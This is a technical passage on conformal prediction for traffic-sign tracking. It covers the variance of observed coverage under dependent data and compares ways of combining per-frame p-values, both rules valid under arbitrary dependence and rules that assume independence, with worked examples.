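This result covers more processes than β-mixing does, but its guarantee is weak. For scores built from the coin-flip stream, Zhai and colleagues show that Θ is at most about 4.4. With that value and ε = 0.1, the bound requires at least about 40,000 calibration scores, and at that size it still allows a coverage error of 15 percentage points. In their simulation, coverage was 88.8% with 32 scores and 90.2% with 4,096. A further condition on the density of the scores improves the rate to 1/√n, but the coin-flip stream does not satisfy that condition.

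### The spread of observed coverage

All these bounds apply to the probability of covering one future input, averaged over possible streams. A tester sees only one stream and counts how often the prediction sets contain the true label. Zhai and colleagues ask whether observing 85% coverage on electricity-demand forecasts would be evidence against a nominal coverage of 90%.

They calibrate once on n scores and test on the next m. If Θ is finite and the score distribution is smooth near the threshold, the observed coverage is approximately normal for large n and m, with mean 1 − ε and standard error

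σ√(1/n + 1/m).

The 1/m term reflects the limited number of test inputs, and the 1/n term reflects random variation in the threshold, which a longer test cannot remove.

Let each input's indicator be 1 if its score is at or below the true (1 − ε)-quantile and 0 otherwise. Then σ² is the sum of the covariances between one indicator and the indicators at every lag, including lag zero. For independent scores, only lag zero contributes, so σ² = ε(1 − ε). Positive correlation between misses increases σ².

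To estimate σ, Zhai and colleagues divide the calibration scores into blocks of length ℓ and compute the share of each block's scores that are at or below the ICP threshold. They estimate σ² as the variance of these shares multiplied by ℓ. The blocks must be long enough to contain most of the dependence, but there must be enough of them to estimate a variance.

The method was tested on two processes whose errors alternate between calm and volatile periods. In the ARCH process, a large value increases the spread of the next. In the stochastic volatility process, the spread varies by itself and changes slowly. With about 524,000 scores each for calibration and testing, the standard deviation of observed coverage was 1.40 times the value for independent scores in the ARCH process and 1.97 times in the stochastic volatility process. A test that ignored the dependence had false alarm rates of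 16% and 32%, respectively, instead of the intended 5%. The block estimate reduced these rates to 5.5% and 5.6%.

With only 512 scores in each part, there were eight blocks, and the false-alarm rates were 10.5% and 12.9%. Replacing the normal distribution with a scaled Student's t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in σ, lowered them to 4.8% and 6.2%.

### Does 85% refute a nominal 90%?

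The coverage lost depends on σ and on the lengths of the calibration and test runs. The table applies the formula to equal numbers of calibration and test inputs. For the sum of nine Gaussian terms, with the absolute error as the score, σ is about 2.1 times its value for independent scores.

| Stream | σ relative to independent scores | Standard error, n = m = 1,000 | Shortfall in standard errors | Standard error, n = m = 10,000 | Shortfall in standard errors |
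|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent scores | 1 | 1.3 points | 3.7 | 0.4 points | 11.8 |
| ARCH | 1.40 | 1.9 points | 2.7 | 0.6 points | 8.4 |
| Stochastic volatility | 1.97 | 2.6 points | 1.9 | 0.8 points | 6.0 |
| Sum of nine terms | 2.1 | 2.8 points | 1.8 | 0.9 points | 5.6 |

A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects beyond 1.96 standard errors. With 1,000 inputs in each run, coverage of 85% is strong evidence against the nominal level if the scores are independent, but borderline in the last two rows. A one-sided test for shortfalls, chosen in advance, has a limit of 1.64 standard errors and would reject in those two rows as well. With 10,000 inputs, coverage of 85% is incompatible with the nominal level for all four streams.

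For the sum of nine terms and n = 1,000, dependence lowers expected coverage by at most 0.8 percentage points, while the standard error of observed coverage is 2.8 points. As n grows, the possible loss shrinks faster (as 1/n) than the standard error (as 1/√n). In a long stationary stream with short-range dependence, a visible shortfall is therefore more likely to be chance than a real loss of average coverage. If the shortfall is too large to be chance, a change in conditions is a more plausible explanation than dependence alone.

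The normal approximation can fail when the stream has long memory, meaning that correlations fade so slowly that their sum is infinite. Zhai and colleagues study Gaussian errors with long memory. When the correlations decay moderately slowly, observed coverage is still approximately normal, because taking the absolute value of an error weakens the correlation between distant scores. With slower decay, the limiting distribution is no longer normal, and the spread shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. In their most extreme simulation it shrinks like n^(−0.2), so halving it eventually takes 32 times as much data. Even with about a million calibration scores and as many test scores, the middle 95% of observed coverages in that simulation ran from 84.3% to 94.0%, so an observed 85% would not refute a nominal 90%.

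For such streams, Zhai and colleagues repeat the whole experiment on short stretches of the calibration data, with a separate threshold and test run for each stretch. They then rescale the resulting coverage errors to the full length using an estimate of how slowly the correlations decay. With a million scores in the extreme case, a nominal 5% test based on this method gave false alarms 5.7% of the time. Two standard methods for dependent data, the moving-block bootstrap and a normal approximation with an adjusted variance, gave them about 44% of the time.

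On actual demand forecasts for New England, with one year of hourly data for calibration and another for testing, the observed coverage was 91.2%. Treating the hours as exchangeable gives a 95% range of 89.1% to 90.9%, which leads to rejecting the nominal 90%. The method for long memory gives a range of 84.4% to 93.5%, so the observed coverage is consistent with the nominal level. This is weak support for the forecasts, because the range is wide enough to hide a substantial error in coverage, and even an observed 85% would have fallen inside it. The wider range also relies on a Gaussian long-memory model that Zhai and colleagues adopt as a working approximation.

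### What changes for short tracks

Traffic-sign tracks violate the assumptions behind these results. Scores tend to fall as the car approaches a sign, so a track is not stationary. Joining tracks end to end does not fix this, because the scores would jump back up at the start of each track. A 30-frame track is also too short for approximations that improve as a stream gets longer, and a new sign does not continue the stream on which ICP was calibrated. The theory of Zhai and colleagues also requires a predictor trained on independent data.

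The block idea carries over if the tracks are independent, equally long and drawn from the same population. Each track then serves as one block, and its frames can depend on one another in any way. Let s be the standard deviation, across tracks, of the share of frames whose true-label score is at or below the threshold. With G calibration tracks and H test tracks, the standard error of observed coverage is about s√(1/G + 1/H) when G and H are both large. In the earlier extreme case, where ICP gets each track entirely right or entirely wrong, s is 0.3 at ε = 0.1. With 100 calibration and 100 test tracks, random variation in the threshold raises the standard error from 3 points to 4.2. An observed coverage of 85% is then only 1.2 standard errors below 90%.

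## Combining p-values when their dependence is unknown

For every candidate label, a track yields one p-value per frame. To choose a label, the car needs a single p-value for the whole window of K frames, but the dependence between frames is usually unknown. Some rules for merging p-values are valid under every possible dependence. Because these rules allow for the worst case, they need stronger evidence to reject a wrong label. How much stronger depends on whether the evidence is steady across the window or comes from a few frames.

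### One hypothesis tested K times

For a candidate label y, let p₁, …, p_K be its p-values in the K most recent frames. They all test the hypothesis that y is the object's true label throughout this window. If the hypothesis is true and ICP's assumptions hold in every frame, each p-value is valid. If the merged p-value is also valid, the set of labels whose merged p-value exceeds ε excludes the true label with probability at most ε.

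Testing many different hypotheses is a separate problem, in which the tester wants to find the false ones without rejecting any true one. Vovk and Wang (2018), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, build a procedure for this from merged p-values. It rejects a hypothesis only if the merged p-value is small for every group of hypotheses that includes it. Applied to a window, such a procedure could show in which frames y is wrong, but the car does not need this information if the object stays the same.

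The number of candidate labels requires no correction either. Each label is a separate hypothesis, but even with dozens of labels only one is true, and the prediction set is wrong only if it excludes that one.

If the object changes inside the window, no single label is correct for every frame, and the guarantee no longer applies. Suppose the tracking software jumps from a "speed limit 80" sign to a "speed limit 30" sign after two of four frames. The p-values might be 0.01, 0.01, 0.40 and 0.60 for "30", and 0.40, 0.60, 0.01 and 0.01 for "80". Multiplying the smallest p-value by four gives 0.04 for both labels, so at ε = 0.05 the prediction set excludes both, including the correct label for the current sign. Doubling the average gives 0.51 for both, so the set includes the outdated label as well as the current one. Merging therefore depends on the tracker starting a new window for each new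 object.

### Merging functions

A merging function turns any K valid p-values into one valid p-value, whatever their dependence, and its result never falls when one of the inputs rises.

Neither the smallest p-value nor the average is a merging function. With 30 independent frames, the smallest p-value for the true label is 0.05 or less in 79% of windows. For the average, suppose that in 10% of windows p₁ is uniform between 0 and 0.1 and p₂ equals 0.1 − p₁, while in the other 90% both are uniform between 0.1 and 1. Each p-value is then uniform between 0 and 1, and so valid on its own, but the average is exactly 0.05 in 10% of windows, twice the rate that ε = 0.05 allows.

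Multiplying by a constant makes both rules valid. The Bonferroni rule multiplies the smallest p-value by K, so it rejects the true label only if some p-value is ε/K or less. Each of the K frames produces such a p-value with probability at most ε/K, so the probability that at least one does is at most ε. The largest p-value needs no correction, because it can be ε or less only if p₁ is too.

Vovk and Wang place these rules in one family based on the generalized mean

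M_r = ((p₁^r + … + p_K^r)/K)^(1/r).

A low r gives more weight to the small p-values and a high r to the large ones. The minimum, the geometric mean and the maximum are the limits as r approaches −∞, 0 and ∞.

| r | Mean | Factor that makes it valid | Factor for K = 4 | Factor for K = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | Minimum (Bonferroni) | K | 4 | 30 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | Grows roughly like ln K | 3.22 | 5.99 |
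| 0 | Geometric mean | e | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| ∞ | Maximum | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For other values of r above −1, the factor (r + 1)^(1/r) is enough, and for values below −1, the factor is r/(r + 1) × K^(1+1/r). The factor 2 for the arithmetic mean is the smallest possible for every K. The factor e is slightly larger than necessary in short windows. The smallest valid factor is 2.66 for four frames and within 1% of e for five or more.

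The harmonic factor has no simple formula, so the values above come from solving an equation that Vovk and Wang derive. Their table lists the factor divided by ln K, which is why it shows 2.32 for K = 4. A simpler factor, e ln K, is valid for K > 2 but larger, at 3.77 for four frames and 9.25 for 30.

Rüger's rule (1978) uses one p-value from the sorted list. If p₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest of K p-values, then (K/k)p₍ₖ₎ is a valid p-value, provided the user fixes k in advance. The proof uses Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative quantity with mean m is at least c with probability at most m/c. The expected number of p-values at or below kε/K is at most K × kε/K = kε, so the probability that k or more are that small is at most ε. The rule gives the Bonferroni rule when k = 1, the maximum when k = K, and roughly twice the median when k = K/2.

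An intermediate k also gives some protection against a stray frame. Suppose one frame of four shows a different object, so its p-value for the correct label is close to zero. Bonferroni then always rejects the label. Twice the second-smallest p-value rejects it only if at least one of the other three p-values is ε/2 or less, which has a probability of at most 1.5ε. The bound for twice the arithmetic mean is slightly lower, at 1.33ε.

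The smallest result of Rüger's rule over all k is not a valid p-value in general. Hommel showed in 1983 that multiplying it by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K makes it valid. This factor is 2.08 for four frames and 3.99 for 30.

### Why the factors 2 and e are enough

Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, give a short proof for the arithmetic mean. Fix a level ε and convert each p-value into a score

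f(p) = (2/ε)(1 − p/ε)₊,

where the plus sign means that negative values become zero. For a uniformly distributed p-value, the expected score is the area of a triangle with height 2/ε and base ε, which is 1. A valid p-value that tends to be larger than a uniform one has a lower expected score, because f decreases as p increases. The average of the K scores therefore has an expected value of at most 1. Dependence does not matter here, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Ramdas and Wang call a nonnegative quantity of this kind an e-value. By Markov's inequality, it reaches 1/ε with probability at most ε.

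Now suppose twice the mean p-value, 2p̄, is ε or less. The average score is then at least

(2/ε)(1 − p̄/ε) ≥ (2/ε) × 1/2 = 1/ε.

So 2p̄ can be ε or less only when the average score reaches 1/ε, and the probability of that is at most ε.

The geometric mean needs a different score,

g(p) = (1/ε)(ln(ε/p))₊.

Its expected value for a uniform p-value is again 1, because the integral of −ln u from 0 to 1 is 1. If e times the geometric mean is ε or less, the average of ln(ε/pₖ) is at least 1, so the average score is at least 1/ε. Markov's inequality then completes the proof as before.

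The rules lose power because their proofs allow for p-values that are all small in the same few windows and exactly offset one another there, as in the example with p₁ and 0.1 − p₁. Frames of one sign are more likely to resemble one another. If all K frames in a window have the same uniform p-value, twice the mean rejects the true label with probability ε/2, e times the geometric mean with probability ε/e, and Bonferroni with probability ε/K. At ε = 0.05 and K = 30, these error rates are 2.5%, 1.8% and 0.17%. Because these rates are so far below the 5% the user allows, the rules also keep wrong labels longer than necessary.

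### Two windows of four frames

Suppose the true label has p-values 0.30, 0.22, 0.04 and 0.50 in four frames, and a wrong label has 0.02 in every frame. A predictor that used only the third frame would reject the true label at ε = 0.05.

| Rule | True label | Wrong label | Rejects the wrong label at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni (4 × minimum) | 0.16 | 0.08 | No |
| 3.22 × harmonic mean | 0.37 | 0.064 | No |
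| e × geometric mean | 0.52 | 0.054 | No |
| Hommel | 0.33 | 0.042 | Yes |
| 2 × arithmetic mean | 0.53 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 2 × second-smallest p-value | 0.44 | 0.04 | Yes |
| Maximum | 0.50 | 0.02 | Yes |

Every rule keeps the true label. The geometric mean narrowly fails to reject the wrong label, even with the smallest valid factor for four frames (2.66), which gives a combined p-value of 0.053.

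When the evidence is steady, Bonferroni does worse than any single frame. One frame gives the wrong label a p-value of 0.02, which is low enough to reject it, but the combined p-value is 0.08 for four such frames and 0.60 for 30. Bonferroni multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of frames, K, to correct for picking the most extreme frame after seeing them all. Picking gains nothing when every frame is equally extreme, but the correction still applies.

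Bonferroni is the better choice when one frame is far clearer than the others. For a wrong label with p-values 0.001, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, it gives a combined p-value of 0.004. The harmonic rule gives 0.013, e times the geometric mean gives 0.28, the maximum gives 0.60, and twice the arithmetic mean gives 0.75.

No merging function can give the steady window a p-value below 0.02, however many frames it contains. The K frames might be exact copies, all with the same uniform p-value U. If U is at most 0.02, the merged p-value is no larger than the one the rule gives a window of constant 0.02. This happens with probability 0.02, so a valid rule must give that window at least 0.02. Repeated evidence can lower the merged p-value further only if something is known about the dependence. The rules of Fisher, Stouffer and Cauchy, covered in the next section, rely on such knowledge.

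Merging under unknown dependence therefore does not accumulate evidence as one might hope. It helps because we do not have to know in advance which frame will be informative, and because one unlucky frame, like the third frame for the true label, need not decide the outcome.

Vovk and Wang compared the rules in what they call a simplistic simulation. They merged the p-values from K tests of whether a normal population has mean zero, whose samples overlapped or were correlated to different degrees. Bonferroni had high power when the tests were independent or only moderately related. The arithmetic mean did well when they were closely related, and the geometric mean did well in most settings. The harmonic mean and the maximum almost always did poorly.

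*Admissible ways of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (Vovk, Wang and Wang, 2021) reports better results for the harmonic mean, but in a simulation that merged a million p-values, only 1,000 of which came from observations that violated the hypothesis. A wrong traffic-sign label probably fits badly in most frames of a window rather than one in a thousand, so the earlier simulation is the closer analogy. Its results favour the arithmetic or geometric mean for consecutive frames, although neither simulation used a classifier or images.

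The size of the calibration set also limits which rule can be used. With n calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the smallest possible Bonferroni value is K/(n + 1). To reject any label at ε = 0.05, a window of K = 30 frames needs at least 599 calibration examples under Bonferroni, 54 under the geometric rule and 39 under the arithmetic rule, compared with 19 for a single frame.

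### Which rules can be improved for free

A merging function is admissible if no other merging function gives combined p-values that are never larger and sometimes smaller. A user has no statistical reason to keep an inadmissible function, since another function with the same guarantee rejects in all the same cases and in some others.

As Vovk and colleagues point out, the maximum is inadmissible because p₁ alone is valid and never larger. The same holds for the p-value of any frame chosen in advance. Merging therefore gains nothing in the steady window, where the maximum is 0.02. A car that always used only the newest frame, usually the closest view of the sign, would also get 0.02 there, and in other windows it would often get less than the maximum.

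Bonferroni is admissible, meaning that any other valid rule that gives a smaller combined p-value in some windows gives a larger one in others. An admissible rule can still suit the data poorly, and Bonferroni fails to reject the wrong label in the steady window. For two frames, Bonferroni is the only admissible rule that ignores the order of the p-values. Twice the arithmetic mean, for example, is p₁ + p₂, which is never less than the Bonferroni value of twice the smaller p-value.

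With three or more frames, the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic rules all have improved versions. For the arithmetic and geometric rules, an improvement follows from the proofs above. The scores f and g are zero for every p-value above ε, while the plain means still count its full size. The improved rule averages the scores directly and returns the smallest ε at which that average reaches 1/ε. For the arithmetic rule with four frames, the result is the smaller of the sum of the three smallest p-values and twice the mean.

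The gain can be large when one frame disagrees with the rest. Suppose a wrong label has p-values of 0.01 in three frames and 0.90 in a fourth, blurred frame that happens to fit it well. Twice the mean is 0.47, but the improved arithmetic rule gives 0.03. The improved geometric rule lowers the merged value from 0.084 to 0.038, and Bonferroni gives 0.04. In the two windows of the table, the improved arithmetic rule gives the same values as the plain one.

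Vovk and colleagues suspect that the improved arithmetic rule is admissible for three or more frames but could not prove it. They also improve Hommel's rule, calling their version the grid harmonic rule. For p-values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, it lowers the merged value from 0.083 to 0.0625, and the possible gain grows with K. Their proof that this rule is admissible covers only values of K that are not prime. For two and three frames, they found rules that beat it by treating the p-values unequally.

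### When the p-values are exchangeable

Smaller merged values are possible when the p-values are exchangeable, as when a statistician repeatedly splits one dataset at random and computes a p-value from each split. Ramdas and Wang present rules for this case, based on 2025 work by Gasparin, Wang and Ramdas.

The arithmetic version computes the mean of the first p-value, of the first two, of the first three and so on, and doubles the smallest of these running means. The result never exceeds twice the overall mean, because the overall mean is one of the running means. For p-values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20, the running means are 0.01, 0.015, 0.02 and 0.065, so the merged value is 0.02, while twice the overall mean is 0.13. For the true label in the earlier example, the merged value falls from 0.53 to 0.37. For the steady window it stays at 0.04, because all the running means are equal. The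 geometric mean has a corresponding version with the factor e instead of 2.

The gain requires a rule that depends on the order of the p-values. Shuffling any set of p-values at random makes them exchangeable, and it does not change the result of a rule that ignores order. If such a rule is valid for exchangeable p-values, it is therefore valid under any dependence. The ordinary mean ignores order, so exchangeability cannot justify a smaller factor for it.

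Consecutive frames rarely meet the condition, because neighbouring frames look more alike than distant ones and the p-values may rise or fall as the sign gets larger. The running-mean rule is especially sensitive to such a trend because its result is never more than 2p₁. At ε = 0.05, a first p-value of 0.025 is enough to reject a label, whatever the later p-values are. The first frame is usually the blurriest, so the true label is most likely to get a small p-value there if the calibration set pools all distances.

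The car could wait for the full window and shuffle the frames itself. The rule is then valid under any dependence, as long as the car shuffles only once. But the result then depends partly on the random order. The true label's four p-values can give anything from 0.08, if the 0.04 comes first, to 0.53, if they come in descending order.

Another randomized rule multiplies the arithmetic mean by 2/(2 − U), where U is a random number between 0 and 1, so the factor lies between 1 and 2. Ramdas and Wang note that randomization is undesirable in many applications. In a car, identical images could lead to different decisions, which would make a failure harder to reproduce.

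### What each frame must contribute

Merging guarantees a valid p-value only if the p-value from each frame is valid. Suppose the true label's p-value in each frame is too small too often, so that for every t, the probability that it is t or less can be as high as c times t, instead of at most t. The error rate after merging with the rules in the first table can then be as high as c times ε.

The earlier example with ten calibration tracks of 30 identical frames shows that this can happen. The true label of a new sign gets a p-value of 1/301 with probability 1/11. If the new sign's frames are also identical, every frame in the window gives the same p-value, and twice their mean is 2/301, or about 0.007. At ε = 0.01, the merged rule therefore rejects the true label in 9.1% of tracks, the same rate as with a single frame. The factor 2 allows for dependence between the p-values in a window,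 but the error here comes from the comparison with the calibration frames, which is the same for every frame in the window.

Merging rules that ignore the order of the frames need a valid p-value only for a frame drawn at random from the window, not at each position. This is because randomly shuffling the frames puts a randomly drawn frame at every position without changing the merged value. Early frames can therefore have too many small p-values if later frames have correspondingly few.

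This helps a car that merges all the frames of a complete approach, provided the calibration frames come from similar approaches, but not a car that has to decide early. In the earlier example, all of ICP's errors at ε = 0.05 fell in the first six frames. A randomly drawn frame then has an error rate of 5% across all 30 frames but 25% across the first six, so the merged value for the shorter window may not be valid.

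## Combination rules that assume independent p-values

Suppose a candidate label has a p-value of 0.1 in each of nine frames. No merging function from the previous section can give it a combined p-value below 0.1, because the nine frames might be copies of one image. If the frames were independent, nine such p-values would be much rarer, and a rule that assumed independence could return 0.0013. Several classical rules gain power by assuming independence, but consecutive frames violate that assumption.

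Each of these rules uses a function f to condense the K p-values into one number, with low numbers counting against the label. The combined p-value is the probability that K independent, uniformly distributed p-values would give a number at least as low as the observed one. If the K p-values really are independent and uniform, the combined p-value is at most ε with probability exactly ε, whatever f is. The choice of f affects only how quickly the rule rejects wrong labels.

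Boursinos and Koutsoukos tested several rules that assume independent p-values on traffic signs. They expected p-values from consecutive frames to be dependent, but reasoned that the rules might still be valid at the significance levels that matter in practice.

### Fisher's and Stouffer's rules

Fisher's rule multiplies the p-values. If p is uniform, −2 ln p has a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and the sum of K independent terms of this kind has one with 2K. With t for the product and L = −ln t, the combined p-value is

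t × (1 + L + L²/2! + … + L^(K−1)/(K−1)!).

The true label in the previous section had p-values of 0.30, 0.22, 0.04 and 0.50. Their product is 0.00132, so L is 6.63, the bracket is 78.2 and the combined p-value is 0.103.

Stouffer's rule converts each p-value into a z-score, the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. For the same four frames, the z-scores are 0.52, 0.77, 1.75 and 0. The sum of K independent standard normal variables has a standard deviation of √K, so the rule divides the total, 3.05, by √4 = 2. The result, 1.52, corresponds to a combined p-value of 0.064.

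In Stouffer's rule, a p-value of 0.99 exactly cancels one of 0.01, and the combined value is 0.5. Fisher's rule gives 0.056 for the same pair, because a p-value near 1 barely changes the product of the p-values.

Boursinos and Koutsoukos also used a version of Stouffer's rule that gives recent frames more weight. The i-th frame in the window, counting from the oldest, gets a weight proportional to i, and the rule divides the weighted sum by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. In a window of nine frames, the newest has 20% of the total weight and the oldest about 2%. With these weights, the true label's combined value is 0.091. If the p-value of 0.04 had come in the newest frame instead of the third, the combined value would be 0.049, and the car would reject the correct label at ε = 0.05.

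### The minimum and the Cauchy combination

The smallest of K independent uniform p-values is at or below x with probability 1 − (1 − x)^K. For the true label, the smallest of the four p-values is 0.04, so the combined p-value is 1 − 0.96⁴ = 0.151, slightly less than the Bonferroni value of 0.16. More generally, the r-th smallest p-value has a Beta(r, K − r + 1) distribution. Using the second-smallest p-value, 0.22, gives a combined p-value of 0.21, about half of the 0.44 that Rüger's rule gives without assuming independence.

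Liu and Xie (2018), in *Cauchy combination test*, proposed a rule based on the Cauchy distribution, which is symmetric around zero and has such heavy tails that its mean does not exist. They convert each p-value into

h = tan((0.5 − p)π),

which has a standard Cauchy distribution if p is uniform. If T is the average of the K values of h, the combined p-value is 1/2 − arctan(T)/π. The true label has h-values of 0.73, 1.21, 7.92 and 0, so T is 2.46 and the combined p-value is 0.123. Unequal weights are also possible, provided that they add up to one.

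The formula works because the average of independent standard Cauchy variables is also standard Cauchy, however many there are. Boursinos and Koutsoukos print the formula with a sum instead of an average, and the sum is K times as spread out. As printed, the formula would give the true label a combined p-value of 0.032, and with nine independent p-values it would reject a true label 31% of the time at ε = 0.05. The calibration errors they report for the rule are much smaller than a sum would produce, so the mistake is probably only in the printed formula.

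The next table applies the rules to the true label and to the previous section's two wrong labels, with the oldest frame first.

| Rule | True label: 0.30, 0.22, 0.04, 0.50 | Wrong label: 0.02 in every frame | Wrong label: 0.001, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 0.103 | 0.00012 | 0.021 |
| Stouffer | 0.064 | 0.00002 | 0.061 |
| Stouffer, recent frames weighted | 0.091 | 0.00009 | 0.32 |
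| Minimum | 0.151 | 0.078 | 0.004 |
| Cauchy | 0.123 | 0.020 | 0.004 |

Fisher's and Stouffer's rules accumulate steady evidence, so they combine four p-values of 0.02 into a much smaller one, while the Cauchy rule returns 0.02. The Cauchy rule does best when one frame is much clearer than the rest, because h is roughly 1/(πp) for small p and the smallest p-values therefore dominate the average, as they do in the harmonic mean. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence*, prove that the ratio of the Cauchy combination to the harmonic mean tends to 1 as the smallest p-value approaches zero, as long as no p-value is close to 1.

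That last condition matters because h is as extreme near 1 as it is near 0. Suppose a wrong label has p-values of 0.01 in three frames. The Cauchy rule gives 0.014 if the fourth p-value is 0.90, but 0.994 if it is 0.999. A conformal p-value can also be exactly 1, when every calibration score is at least as large as the new score. Both h and the z-score are then minus infinity, so the Cauchy and Stouffer rules return 1 regardless of the p-values in the other frames.

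P-values of zero cause the opposite problem, and they can occur in the traffic-sign study because Boursinos and Koutsoukos omit the +1 terms from the p-value formula. Under any rule in the table, a single zero makes the combined value zero, except that Stouffer's and the Cauchy rule are undefined if another frame has a p-value of exactly 1.

### The effect of dependent frames

Now suppose all the frames in a window are the same image, as they would be if the camera froze. Every frame then gives the true label the same p-value, which is uniform if the single-frame p-value is. With nine frames, Fisher's rule at ε = 0.05 rejects the label when the geometric mean of the p-values is 0.201 or less. The geometric mean of nine identical p-values is simply that p-value, so the error rate is 20.1%. (The geometric rule that is valid under any dependence requires a mean below about 0.018.)

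Stouffer's rule multiplies the common z-score by nine and divides the result by three, so a z-score of 0.55 is enough to reach the 5% threshold of 1.64. A true label exceeds 0.55 with probability 29.2%. The next table gives the error rates for other window lengths.

| Rule at ε = 0.05 | 4 identical frames | 9 identical frames | 30 identical frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 14.4% | 20.1% | 26.8% |
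| Stouffer | 20.5% | 29.2% | 38.2% |
| Stouffer, recent frames weighted | 18.4% | 26.9% | 36.5% |
| Minimum | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Cauchy | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Fisher's and Stouffer's rules get worse with longer windows because they treat each repeated image as new evidence. A smaller ε also increases the relative error. At ε = 0.01 and nine frames, Fisher's rule rejects the true label 14.5% of the time and Stouffer's 21.9%.

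Much weaker dependence also raises the error rate. If the z-scores are jointly normal and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of Stouffer's statistic is 1 + (K − 1)ρ instead of 1. This is the same factor that reduced the effective number of test frames when errors within a track were correlated. With nine frames and ε = 0.05, the error rate is 11.0% at ρ = 0.1 and 23.1% at ρ = 0.5. Dividing the statistic by the square root of this factor would restore the 5% error rate, but that requires knowing ρ.

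Using only every fifth or tenth frame would reduce the correlation but not remove it. A faded or partly covered sign looks unusual from every distance, so its true label may have small p-values in frames that are far apart in time.

The minimum rule is safe under any dependence, for almost the same reason as Bonferroni. At ε = 0.05 it rejects a label if any p-value is at or below 1 − 0.95^(1/K). The probability that it rejects the true label is at most K times that threshold, which is below 5.13% for any K. Assuming independence therefore gains very little here, but it can also do very little harm. Rules based on other order statistics are not protected in this way. For example, the largest of nine independent p-values is below 0.717 with probability 5%, so a rule based on the largest would use 0.717 as its threshold. In windows of nine identical frames, the p-values are also identical, and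 the rule would reject the true label 71.7% of the time.

### What theory supports the Cauchy rule

If the p-values are identical, so are their h-values, and the average is the same standard Cauchy variable. The Cauchy rule is therefore exact for independent p-values, identical p-values, and mixtures of the two, such as when a camera freezes in some windows and delivers independent frames in the others. Chen and colleagues prove that no other rule based on a generalized mean has this property for every K.

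Real frames lie between these extremes, where the theory is weaker. Liu and Xie assume that the p-values come from test statistics and that every pair of these statistics is jointly normal. They prove that the error rate divided by ε approaches 1 as ε approaches zero, for any correlations and any fixed number of p-values. This result does not bound the error rate at a given ε, such as 0.05, and they list such a bound as an open question.

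They checked the approximation by simulating between 5 and 500 normal test statistics under 150 combinations of size and correlation structure, with ε from 0.1 down to 0.00001. The error rate was generally close to ε, and closest when ε was smallest. Simulations with a heavier-tailed distribution gave similar results. Long, Li and colleagues (2021) relaxed the normality assumption in *The Cauchy Combination Test under Arbitrary Dependence Structures* and showed that six popular copulas (models of how variables depend on one another) satisfy their weaker conditions.

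Liu and Xie designed the test for genetic studies, where the important p-values are often below one in a million. An approximation that improves as ε shrinks suits such studies well. A traffic-sign system works at levels such as 0.01 or 0.05, where the limit is less informative. Nobody has shown that p-values from the system's frames meet any of these conditions.

The result of Long and colleagues does not cover every possible dependence, although their paper's title includes the phrase "arbitrary dependence". The Cauchy rule fails on the same two-frame example as the plain average in the previous section. In that example, the two p-values add up to 0.1 in 10% of windows. For any such pair, the average of the h-values is at least 6.31, which corresponds to a combined p-value of 0.05 or less. The rule therefore rejects the true label in 10% of windows at a nominal level of 5%.

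The worst case gets worse as K grows. For small ε, the Cauchy rule needs nearly the same correction factor as the harmonic mean to be valid under every dependence. Chen and colleagues calculate a factor of 6.6 for 50 p-values at ε = 0.01. Frames of one sign are unlikely to offset one another as precisely as the worst case requires, so the Cauchy rule is a more plausible choice for tracks than Fisher's or Stouffer's. However, like any rule that is exact for identical frames, it cannot combine a run of equal p-values into a smaller one.

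### Dependence through a shared calibration set

Conformal p-values are dependent even when the inputs are independent, because every frame's score is compared with the same calibration scores. If those calibration scores happen to be unusually low, the p-values for all new inputs will be too small.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) calculates the strength of this effect. It tests whether a batch of new, independent inputs comes from the same distribution as a reference set, which corresponds to testing one candidate label against that label's own calibration images. With n calibration examples and no ties, any two of the p-values have a correlation of 1/(n + 2). Applying the same transformation, such as a logarithm, to both p-values does not change their correlation.

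With 1,000 calibration examples this correlation is only 0.001, but it affects every pair of inputs. With K inputs and n calibration examples, the variance of Fisher's statistic grows by a factor of about 1 + γ, where γ = K/n. Bates and colleagues prove that when K and n are both large, the error rate of Fisher's rule approaches the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z/√(1 + γ), where z is the usual threshold (1.64 for ε = 0.05). With three times as many new inputs as calibration examples, the error rate is 20.5% instead of 5%.

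A traffic-sign window is usually much smaller than the calibration set. For 30 independent frames and 1,000 calibration examples, the formula gives an error rate of about 5.3%. If each class has its own calibration set and "stop" has only 120 examples, the rate is 7.1%. These figures are averages over calibration sets, but a deployed car has only one. In the second case, about one calibration set in ten would give an error rate of 15.8% or more. But with 1,000 examples and nine frames, the effect of sharing a calibration set is negligible compared with the 20% error rate for identical frames.

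Bates and colleagues also give a corrected test. Write F for Fisher's statistic, −2 times the sum of the logarithms. Under the hypothesis its mean is approximately 2K, and sharing a calibration set leaves this mean unchanged while it widens the spread. The correction therefore shrinks only the distance from the mean, replacing F with

2K + (F − 2K)/√(1 + γ),

and compares the result with the usual chi-squared threshold. Simply dividing F by √(1 + γ) would lower the mean as well, which makes the test too cautious. For the true label's four p-values, F is 13.26. With 99 calibration examples the corrected statistic is 13.16, and the combined p-value rises from 0.103 to 0.107. The theory behind the correction assumes large K and n, so with four frames this only illustrates the arithmetic.

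A second repair adjusts each p-value before combining. Bates and colleagues raise the p-values just enough that, with probability 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, they are valid for every ε at once. Once the calibration set is fixed, independent inputs have independent p-values, so Fisher's rule works without further correction. The adjustment loses some power. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, a p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.038, and the smallest possible one rises from 0.001 to 0.0046.

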